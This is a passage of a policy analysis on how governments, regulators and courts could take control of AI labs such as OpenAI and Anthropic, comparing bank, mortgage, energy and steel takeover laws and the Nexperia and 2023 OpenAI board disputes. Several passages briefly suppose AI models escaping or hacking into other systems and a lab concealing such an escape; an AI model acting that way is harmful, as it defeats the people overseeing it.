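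The Pentagon has good reason to replace a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical AI system, but this does not give it any say in who governs that supplier. Thayer (2026), supporting the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, reasonably argued that such control creates real uncertainty for a military that depends on the system.

The exclusion also failed to make Anthropic drop either restriction, even though the company told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut that claim. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A lab with that much commercial business can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

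The Washington ruling could also cause trouble for a controller appointed by a state court. Suppose a receiver's new directors had OpenAI's models trained to refuse a wider range of cyber operations. On the majority's reading, the department could treat that training as manipulation of the product and exclude the lab from military work. The receiver would then have to choose between the safety measure that justified his appointment and some of the revenue he was supposed to preserve.

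### How foreign owners hand over their votes

The federal arrangement closest to a takeover of a parent board comes from the rules on classified work. An American company needs a facility clearance to do this work, and a company under foreign control cannot normally keep one unless its parent gives up some influence over it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of War, negotiates the terms. The strictest arrangements are the voting trust and the proxy agreement.

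In a voting trust, the foreign parent transfers legal title to its shares to trustees. In a proxy agreement, it keeps the title but signs over its voting rights. Either way, outsiders, usually three, take over the parent's role. They must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the parent or its subsidiary, and the agency must approve them. They join the subsidiary's board, supervise its managers and act independently of the parent.

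Under a proxy agreement, the parent still collects dividends and keeps a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the business, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. The subsidiary keeps its staff and customers. Leonardo DRS, the American arm of an Italian defence group, operated under such an agreement for years.

A judge who wanted to give a receiver the OpenAI Foundation's votes without its shares could borrow much from these agreements. They show that outsiders can vote a parent's shares for years while the business continues, and they contain tested wording on which decisions stay with the owner. They are less useful as evidence that a hostile takeover would work, because everyone involved agreed to them.

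The agency cannot impose a proxy agreement on an unwilling parent. The parent signs because its subsidiary would otherwise lose its clearance and then its classified contracts, which may be most of the subsidiary's business. Anthropic risked its Pentagon work over two restrictions, even though it had a Top Secret facility clearance that took 18 months of vetting to obtain. It would therefore be very unlikely to give up control of its board to keep the same customer.

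The rules also cover only foreign ownership, and the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are both American. Either could copy the arrangement voluntarily, perhaps to settle a lawsuit. The Foundation would probably have to notify California's attorney general before signing its Class N votes over to cleared outsiders.

Clearance rules give the federal government some indirect influence over a lab's management. The senior manager of a cleared company, normally the chief executive, must personally hold a clearance. A controller who replaced that manager with someone who couldn't get a clearance would put the lab's classified work at risk, even if the replacement was good at running a safe company.

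Foreign-investment review can reach the board more directly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. The government can use that threat to demand conditions, including ones about directors.

Japan's Nippon Steel accepted such conditions in June 2025 to complete its purchase of U.S. Steel. The company gave the American government a "golden share", with the right to appoint one director and veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. The committee could make similar demands of a foreign fund that wanted control of a lab, but not while the controlling owner is American.

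### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

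The companies promised internal controls on their models during training and deployment, including measures to stop the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator and is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

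The accord's division of labour resembles the one between a court-appointed monitor and a board, but no court is involved. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The directors choose the committee's members, and nobody in government gains the power to remove the directors.

A state attorney general might still find the accord useful. Adelphi University's trustees lost their seats partly because they had never informed themselves about what they were approving. A lab's directors who ignored an auditor's written warning would be in a worse position, because the state could show what they knew and when. A company that advertised controls it did not have would also risk a claim for deceptive business practices. Directors worried about either outcome might prefer an auditor who writes vague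 warnings, and the accord lets them choose one.

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. A statute could require the auditor to report to a regulator, or let a judge fill the committee's seats if the company ignored repeated warnings, but the accord has no such provisions.

### Control in exchange for money

The government could also buy shares. Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI labs in early June 2026, and The Cairo Review treats the government's earlier investment in the chipmaker Intel as a possible precedent. The government acquired about 10 per cent of Intel in 2025, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake on those terms would give it almost no control over a lab. Senator Sanders's plan for half-ownership would give it much more, because the plan includes board representation.

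The government gained far more control when it rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). On 16 September 2008, with AIG about to run out of cash, the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion. In return the government wanted a 79.9 per cent stake and a new chief executive. AIG's board agreed that night, because the alternative was bankruptcy.

A trust created in January 2009 held the AIG shares for the Treasury's benefit, and its three trustees voted them rather than the government itself. AIG kept paying claims and selling insurance, and the trust ended in 2011 when the Treasury received common stock in its place. In form, the arrangement is very close to putting an appointed controller over a company's directors.

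Starr International, a large AIG shareholder led by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In *Starr International v. United States*, a trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve's lending powers did not allow it to demand ownership and control of AIG in return for a loan. He awarded no damages, because the shares would probably have been worthless without the loan.

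In 2017 an appeals court threw out that ruling on the equity stake, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and that Starr could not bring it alone. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The courts therefore never settled whether the government may demand control in exchange for a rescue, so the case is weak authority for either side.

The appeals ruling would matter at a lab because whoever controls a company's board normally also controls its right to sue. Directors the government installed would be unlikely to challenge the deal that put them there. Investors might then be able to sue only for harm they had suffered separately from the company.

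This kind of bargain works only when a company needs something it cannot easily get elsewhere. A profitable lab with willing investors could refuse, but one that could not pay its computing bills, or that badly needed government help with chips or electricity, might accept. By then, though, the government would be rescuing the lab from its creditors, possibly years after the safety problem first worried officials.

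### What the Constitution requires

If the government takes over a business without the owner's agreement, it may have to pay the owner. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even if the takeover is brief and the managers stay.

*United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) arose from the government's seizure of coal mines during a strike in 1943. Officials left Pewee's managers in charge as agents of the government. The Supreme Court held that the seizure was still a taking and upheld an award of $2,241.46 for losses caused by a wage increase that the company paid during the seizure. If the same principle applied to a frontier lab, the government could owe billions of dollars for a few months of losses.

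Taking only the votes attached to a parent's shares is a harder case. The Foundation would keep its 26 per cent and any dividends, so the government could argue that it had taken little of value. Other investors would reply that the new directors had lowered the share price. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided how to value voting rights on their own. A court-appointed receiver would be easier to defend if the state had proved wrongdoing, because the owner would be losing control through its own breach.

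The First Amendment matters if new directors would change what a model tells its users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not alter a private company's choice of what speech to carry merely to get a balance of views that officials prefer. That case was about social media, and the Court sent it back for further analysis. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage of the case that they were.

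A controller would have a strong defence for retraining a model to stop breaking into computers, because that changes what the model does, but almost none for retraining it to praise the president. Many safety measures fall between these extremes. For example, training a model to refuse to explain how to make a pathogen also restricts information. An order could reduce the problem by forbidding the controller to change how models handle political questions and by sending disputed changes to the judge.

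Permanent government control could also subject a lab to the First Amendment. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A private lab under a temporary controller would not meet that test. If Congress set up a national AI company with a permanent government majority on its board, users could plausibly challenge its models' refusals as state censorship.

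A president who ordered officials to take over a lab without authorization from Congress would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because the president needed authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress and had neither.

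In 1947, Congress rejected a proposal to let the government seize businesses in labour disputes. Existing statutes allowed some seizures, but Truman had not met their conditions. The DPA included a seizure power until 1953. His lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

*Youngstown* gives companies more protection against seizure than against losing government customers. Anthropic relied on the case to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. Judge Lin ruled for the company on free speech and due process, but she rejected this claim because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

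Congress could supply the authority that Truman lacked. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review, which describes this as a sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan. It is not clear that anyone in Congress has drafted a receivership or conservatorship for AI developers.

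Such a statute could also limit what judges may do once a takeover begins. The government told Lin that a provision Congress wrote for this purpose barred her from restraining the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acted as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic did not respond to the argument, so she excluded the agency's acts as conservator from her injunction.

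## How do takeover laws for banks and utilities keep services running?

American and British laws let governments take control of certain companies within hours and keep their customers supplied. Congress passed such laws for large banks and for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Parliament passed them for energy suppliers and steelworks. These laws specify who may take over, on what grounds and with whose money. Without them, a state attorney general would have to argue those points in court. None of these laws covers an AI lab, and most are meant for companies that are running out of money, while a dangerous lab might be very profitable.

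### Taking over only a bank's parent

A large American bank is usually a group of companies. Public shareholders own the holding company at the top, which borrows from investors and owns the subsidiaries that take deposits, make loans and trade securities. Until 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, could take over a failed bank but not its parent. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, let the FDIC take over the parent as well.

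The FDIC calls its preferred method single point of entry, because only the parent goes into receivership. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes how it would work:

1. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each recommend the takeover by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the president.
2. If the parent's directors object, a federal judge in Washington has 24 hours to review the decision. The judge can consider only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company was failing, or close to it, and that it was a financial company.
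3. The FDIC becomes receiver, ideally late on a Friday, and creates a new company called a bridge. It moves the subsidiaries and most other assets into the bridge, and leaves the parent's shareholders and unsecured lenders behind.
4. The old board loses office. The FDIC appoints a new board and chief executive, drawing on a list of people it has already vetted, and does not keep the managers responsible for the failure. Nearly everyone else stays.
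5. The bridge puts money into any important subsidiary that needs it, and the subsidiaries open on Monday as usual.
6. After at least nine months, the old parent's lenders receive shares in the restructured business in place of the money they were owed.

In the meantime, the new board runs the business day to day, and the FDIC approves the biggest decisions, such as major sales and the choice of chief executive.

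A simplified example shows who pays for a bank's losses. Suppose a parent company owns a bank with $1,000 billion in assets. The parent itself has $140 billion in assets, made up of $70 billion in the bank's shares, a $50 billion loan to the bank, and $20 billion in cash. The parent's shareholders supplied half of this money and its bondholders the other half. The bank then loses $80 billion on bad loans.

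| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's assets | 1,000 | 920 | 940 |
| Deposits and other outside debts | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Loan from the parent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The bank's equity | 70 | −10 | 60 |

After the loss, the bank owes $10 billion more than it owns. The parent's shares in it are worthless, and the parent can't repay its bondholders in full. The FDIC moves the parent's assets into the bridge, which cancels the $50 billion loan and gives the bank the $20 billion in cash. The bank is now worth $60 billion. The bondholders were owed $70 billion and eventually get shares worth about $60 billion, so they lose about $10 billion. The old shareholders lose all $70 billion, and the depositors lose nothing.

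OpenAI's structure is already close to what this method needs. The Foundation does little business itself, so a new law could put a controller in its place without touching the company that serves customers. Anthropic's trust would give a controller less secure control, because the founders and employees may be able to strip the trust of its powers. Google DeepMind's top company is Alphabet. Federal rules required the largest banks to simplify their holding companies, and a law for labs might similarly have to require each lab to have a single body with the power to decide who runs it.

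The financial half of the method would be much less useful, because the OpenAI Foundation isn't known to have large debts that could absorb a loss, and cancelling debts would not make a model safer.

No regulator has yet used single point of entry on a large American bank under Title II. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said in April 2024 that there would "be questions as to whether it can be done" until the agency did it. No bank of that size has failed in the United States since. The largest failure in more than two years was United Fidelity, which had $5.9 billion in assets when regulators closed it in November, according to CryptoPotato's *Biggest US Bank Failure in Over Two Years* (2026). They sold most of it to another bank without using Title II.

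The closest thing to a test abroad came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse got into trouble, and the result was discouraging. Swiss authorities had prepared to carry out the bank's single-point-of-entry plan, but they feared it would unsettle markets and instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, backed by public money. Officials may not trust an untried procedure in a crisis, even one they have prepared carefully.

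### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. They back roughly 70 per cent of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). In July 2008, as house prices fell, Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let it put either company into conservatorship. The agency used this power on both companies on 6 September, less than six weeks after the law took effect.

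The law gave the agency all the powers of each company's directors, officers and shareholders. Both boards had agreed to the takeover, and the law protected directors from being sued for agreeing. That protection would be worth copying for a lab, whose directors might otherwise resist a takeover mainly because they feared lawsuits from their investors.

The agency replaced the chief executives of both mortgage companies at once, and the companies kept buying mortgages throughout. In November 2008 it appointed new boards and handed most ordinary business back to them. It kept the right to approve major decisions, and the new directors owed their duties to the agency instead of the shareholders.

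Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew about $191 billion of public money to keep going. The Treasury initially promised each company up to $100 billion and later raised the limit. In return, it received senior shares that paid a 10 per cent dividend, and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's common stock.

In 2012 the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the government. By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury more than $300 billion. Private shareholders sued, and the Supreme Court decided their case, *Collins v. Yellen*, in 2021.

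The 2008 law says that no court may "restrain or affect" the agency's use of its powers as conservator. The Court held that this barred the shareholders' claim that the agency had exceeded those powers. It reasoned that the law let the agency act in its own interests, and therefore the public's, even when another course would have been better for the companies. A conservator for a lab would want the same authority, since it might have to delay a profitable model in the public interest. Delaware's legislature has given judges no such instruction, so a receiver there would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

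The bar on court orders still left the government open to some claims. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million because the 2012 change had breached the companies' implied contractual duties to them.

In *Collins*, the Supreme Court also held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the agency's director at will. President Biden replaced the director that day. President Trump later chose Bill Pulte, who removed many of the two companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards. Federal law bars the director from holding any position at either company. KIOS reported that Simon Johnson, an economist whom Pulte removed from one of the boards, considers the move legally dubious, while the agency maintains that Pulte had the authority.

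The risk of political control is a serious argument against a federal conservator for AI labs. A president who could dismiss the conservator at will could put a loyalist in charge of a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people, and a clause like the one in *Collins* would leave judges little power to intervene. Any ban on changing the model's political answers would therefore have to be written into the statute and enforceable in court.

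The conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was supposed to be temporary but was still in place 18 years later (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). The Trump administration had considered selling 5 to 15 per cent of the companies' stock to raise about $30 billion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*). On 20 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would probably deal with their ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November the effort to privatize them had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

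### Bulb

In Britain, an ordinary administrator takes over an insolvent company mainly to benefit its creditors. Parliament created special administration for some essential services, and a special administrator's first duty is to keep the service going.

Bulb supplied gas and electricity to about 1.7 million British households. In 2021 wholesale energy prices rose far above what the regulator, Ofgem, let suppliers charge. When smaller suppliers failed, Ofgem moved their customers to a competitor, but Bulb had too many customers for that. On 24 November 2021, at Ofgem's request, the High Court appointed special administrators from the advisory firm Teneo. The law required them to keep supplying energy at the lowest cost reasonably practicable until they could rescue the company or transfer its customers.

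The special administrators took over Bulb's operating company, while its parent went into ordinary administration. This is the opposite of single point of entry. Running the operating company gave the administrators direct authority over its staff and systems, which a controller who held only the OpenAI Foundation's votes would lack. They still relied on the people who already ran the business. Hayden Wood, one of Bulb's founders, stayed on as chief executive until the summer of 2022, which annoyed some members of Parliament.

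The government paid for the energy Bulb couldn't afford. It didn't let the administrators buy energy far ahead at fixed prices, as suppliers normally do, so the cost rose and fell with the market. In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, estimated the total at £6.5 billion. Prices then fell, and the support cost roughly £3 billion. Octopus Energy, a competitor, took over Bulb's customers in December 2022 and had repaid the money by late 2024.

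Bulb's customers kept their gas and electricity throughout. Octopus could take them on because its electricity was the same as Bulb's. But AI models are not interchangeable, so selling a lab's customers to a rival would preserve much less of the service.

### British Steel

The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 is a useful comparison because it does not require the company to be insolvent. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was losing money at its works in Scunthorpe and planned to close the last two blast furnaces there. The government believed Jingye had stopped buying enough raw materials to keep the furnaces going, and a blast furnace that cools down can be impossible to restart.

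The UK Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, Saturday 12 April 2025. It lets a minister order a steel company in England to keep using particular equipment if the equipment might otherwise fall out of use and the minister thinks keeping it in use is in the public interest. Officials may enter the site by force. If the company disobeys, they may act in its place, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to two years.

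Jingye still owned the works after the act passed, but the government controlled operations there. Officials secured coal and iron ore within days, British Steel appointed an interim chief executive, and both furnaces stayed lit. The government had spent more than £200 million on the company by the end of 2025, and the act did not ensure that the works would be profitable in the future.

A minister with similar powers over a lab could order the operating company to keep its security staff, maintain its servers and stop a training run, without first replacing any board. That would be much faster than any action a state attorney general can take. But at Scunthorpe the government knew what it wanted, and most of the workforce supported the order because it saved their jobs. Officials who gave detailed instructions to a lab would need to understand its systems well enough to know which orders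 were safe.

The speed is also hard to copy, because the British government had a large majority in Parliament and faced little opposition to the bill. Supporters of a similar bill in Congress could not count on either in a dispute over an AI company.

### What would a law for AI labs need?

The statutes differ in who takes control, but most of them provide some version of the same five things.

| Feature | What the takeover laws provide | What exists for an AI lab |
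|---|---|---|
| Statutory trigger | Title II: a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the financial system. Bulb: normally insolvency. Steel act: equipment at risk of falling out of use | No trigger written for labs; a state must use charity, corporate or consumer law |
| Advance planning | Large banks file plans for their own failure. The steel act required none | Safety disclosures, but no known duty to plan for a takeover |
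| Public funding | Treasury credit for bank parents; $191 billion for Fannie and Freddie; about £3 billion for Bulb | None |
| Stay on contract termination | Title II stops many financial partners from leaving because of the takeover | None outside bankruptcy, so each contract's wording matters |
| Limited court review | 24 hours under Title II; hardly any interference with FHFA as conservator | Ordinary lawsuits and appeals |

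A stay temporarily stops the other party to a contract from using a right to end it. Under Title II, a financial partner can't end certain contracts with a subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's parent has failed, as long as the bridge takes over the parent's guarantees within one business day. The subsidiary must still pay its bills during the stay. Because foreign courts might ignore an American statute, regulators also required the largest banks to write similar terms into their contracts.

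The important contracts at a lab would be for computing, chips, loans and software licences. A law could provide that appointing a controller does not count as a change of control, and that suppliers can't end their contracts because of it as long as the lab keeps paying. California and Delaware could start without a new law by asking OpenAI, in a settlement, to add such a clause to its largest contracts as it renews them.

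In May 2026, regulators reported no shortcomings in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks. In every earlier round, at least one bank had fallen short, according to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*. But Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, called the planning process "seriously flawed" and doubted that it added much, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026).

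FDIC chairman Travis Hill wants to rely less on long written plans. He has proposed lower insurance fees for larger banks that can show they would quickly give the agency key records or access to their internal systems before a failure, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). The agency's formal proposal in June would drop most requirements for a communications strategy and no longer require banks to describe the results of their practice exercises, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*.

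Hill's emphasis on access suits a lab better than a 1,000-page plan would, because a lab's systems change so quickly that the plan would soon be out of date. Dropping the exercises from the reports seems less wise. Labs have no history of takeovers to learn from, so a regulator would want to know whether a lab's staff had practised working under a new board. Congress should also explicitly state the duty to plan, because Gould has argued that one set of bank plans rests on no clear statutory authority (OCC (2026)), and a lab's lawyers would surely make the same argument.

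Money is the part of a takeover that states are least able to supply. The FDIC can immediately borrow up to 10 per cent of the value of a failed group's total assets, and more if the Treasury approves a repayment plan. If the group cannot repay the loan, other financial companies must cover the difference, but few AI companies are large enough to share such a bill.

A lab that kept selling its services might need no help, but customers and investors could leave as soon as a takeover began. If Anthropic's reported computing commitments were spread evenly over ten years, the part it can't cancel would cost about $3.5 billion a month. That is nearly as much as the British government's total support for Bulb during its 13-month takeover, about $4 billion at recent exchange rates.

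### When the company is solvent but dangerous

Bank regulators can measure how close a bank is to insolvency by comparing its assets with its debts. They may argue about what its loans are worth, but a judge can check their reasoning in a day. There is no agreed test for the risk that a lab's AI will escape, so a judge who had 24 hours to review a prediction about that risk would probably have to trust the government or refuse the takeover.

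Insolvency also makes it easier to justify taking control from shareholders, because by then their shares are worth little or nothing. A solvent lab's shares may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its investors would have far more to lose than a failed bank's and a much stronger claim for compensation.

The most important difference is that a lab's continued operation could itself endanger the public. Bulb's customers were at risk of losing their supply, so maintaining it protected them. The steel act's purpose is the "continued and safe use" of a steelworks' assets, and at Scunthorpe continued use and safety were compatible because the furnaces would have been destroyed if they had been left to cool.

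A law for labs would therefore have to put safety first and say which activities the controller should preserve. It could require the controller to keep the weights secure and pay the staff who protect them, continue existing services unless he finds them unsafe, and stop new training until he has reviewed it.

Defining what triggers a takeover may be easier than it looks, because some takeover laws already cover misconduct at a solvent company. FHFA may appoint a conservator for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac if the company hides its records, refuses an inspection or wilfully violates a final order to stop a practice. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, a court in England or Wales can put a water company into special administration for a breach of duty so serious that the company should not keep its licence, though nobody used that power in the law's first 30 years.

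Congress could adapt these grounds for labs. A regulator could appoint a controller if a lab concealed a serious escape, refused to let inspectors in or defied a final order to halt a model. As with the missed deadline in the Bishop Estate case, a judge could rule on these grounds without predicting what a model would do next. These grounds would not cover a lab that took a terrible risk and reported it, but an order to stop should be enough if the lab obeyed.

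Because the judge could still need more than a day, Congress might let the controller take over at once but limit him to reversible steps, such as pausing a training run or preserving records, until a fuller hearing a few weeks later. He could not sell the business or delete a model before that hearing.

Even a well-written trigger works only if officials are willing to use it. CryptoPotato reported that the Comptroller's office had put United Fidelity under a formal order over its governance and risk management three years before it failed. Regulators closed the bank only when it was likely to become unable to pay its debts, and by then its failure was expected to cost the FDIC's insurance fund $1.83 billion.

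## What happens when staff or a subsidiary refuse to follow the new board?

Staff or a subsidiary can refuse to follow new directors even when the directors take office with a valid court order. OpenAI's staff got the dismissal of Sam Altman reversed within five days in 2023. At Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, a court took control of the parent's votes in October 2025, and the Chinese factories were still outside its control 13 months later. The head of Arm China, a chip-design company, stayed in charge for almost two years after his board dismissed him. These cases are an imperfect guide to what a court-appointed controller would face, because only OpenAI is an AI lab and no regulator was involved there.

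### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people, and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. That conflicts with the safety rationale that Fan and Nguyen describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025).

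WilmerHale also found that the four directors had not expected to destabilise the company. One of them, OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, testified in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, the signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday. Sutskever also signed, leaving three directors defending the decision. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

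The directors had looked for other managers. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The talks ended without a deal.

### Was it the staff or the investors?

OpenAI's investors had no vote on any of this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Early on Monday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group at Microsoft. The staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them.

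Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. An OpenAI researcher who moved to Microsoft might therefore have resumed their work after a few weeks instead of starting again.

Other investors lobbied for Altman's return and looked into suing. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so many employees had a large financial reason to want Altman back.

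The order of events suggests that the staff mattered more than the investors. Investors pressed the directors all weekend, but on Sunday night the directors still appointed another interim chief executive. They gave in only after the staff's letter. But the letter came within hours of Microsoft's offer, which made the staff's threat much more believable. Without the offer, the staff would have had to split up among several rivals and probably give up the share sale. A regulator planning a takeover would have to deal with the cloud provider and the staff together.

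The episode is evidence of how strong the staff's threat to leave was, but they stayed, so nobody knows how much damage a mass departure would have done. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, warn that the dismissal jeopardised critical knowledge, and Murati's later testimony that the company nearly fell apart supports their warning.

A court-appointed controller would be in a stronger position than the 2023 board. The controller could publish the court's findings and could not hand the company back to placate staff, because only the judge could end the appointment. OpenAI now has several thousand employees, so it would be harder for one company to hire them all. However, Microsoft remains a large shareholder, and under terms the companies announced in October 2025, it may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

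### Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Its European factories make silicon wafers, and factories in Asia cut them into chips, which they package and test, so each half of the business depends on the other. More than 70 per cent of the chips went to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging, according to two people cited in DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*.

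On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, put some of Nexperia's decisions under his supervision, using a law on the availability of goods. He believed the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech, was moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company Zhang controlled. Karremans told parliament that the order was not a takeover (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). It let him block harmful decisions and required ordinary production and exports to continue.

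The next day, some of Nexperia's own directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. In rulings between 7 and 13 October, the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes while the case continues. It kept control of one share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

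This is very close to an order that would give a receiver the OpenAI Foundation's votes but let the Foundation keep its shares. It also took less than two weeks, while the fastest of the American takeovers took eight months. Dutch law let the chamber act before anyone had proved mismanagement, because it had found good reason to doubt how the company was being run. The applicants were insiders who already knew the business, which also helped.

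China retaliated before those rulings. On 4 October it began requiring a licence for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and deliveries stopped. Later that month the Chinese unit told its employees on WeChat that they could reject "external instructions" unless its Chinese legal representative had approved them. It also said that it, not the Dutch headquarters, would pay their salaries.

Nexperia's headquarters accused the managers of its Chinese unit of misappropriating the unit's official seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts for customers' payments and refusing to pay for wafers (*Update on company developments*, 2025). The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had interrupted wafer shipments to its factory, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

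The dispute hurt customers. According to SemiMedia, Honda had to stop making some cars and estimated that chip shortages would cut its operating profit for the year by 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, and its North American sales by roughly 110,000 vehicles. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributed the company's lower worldwide sales forecast partly to weak demand in Asia.

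Beijing began granting exemptions after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but Nexperia stayed divided. When the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it acknowledged that the rift had developed after it imposed its measures and that production had suffered severely. It kept the measures in place because it thought the company needed managers whom neither the shareholder nor the feuding divisions could obstruct.

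The dispute then moved to courts in China and the Netherlands. A court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in some Chinese subsidiaries in August 2026, though Nexperia (2026) said daily operations were unaffected. In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands. Wingtech said the claim was for $2 billion and rejected it, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

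On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the business and to withdraw two of its claims in China. In one of them, Wingtech had demanded all the shares in Nexperia's Dutch company, free of charge, unless the investigation ended. Most of the new obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to a Wingtech filing reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

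The court's appointees now say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries and that these have in effect separated from the rest of the company. Wingtech says the appointees proposed to make the split permanent by leaving Wingtech the Chinese subsidiaries and selling control of the others to new investors. The appointees deny that they are currently trying to divide the company, and they are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

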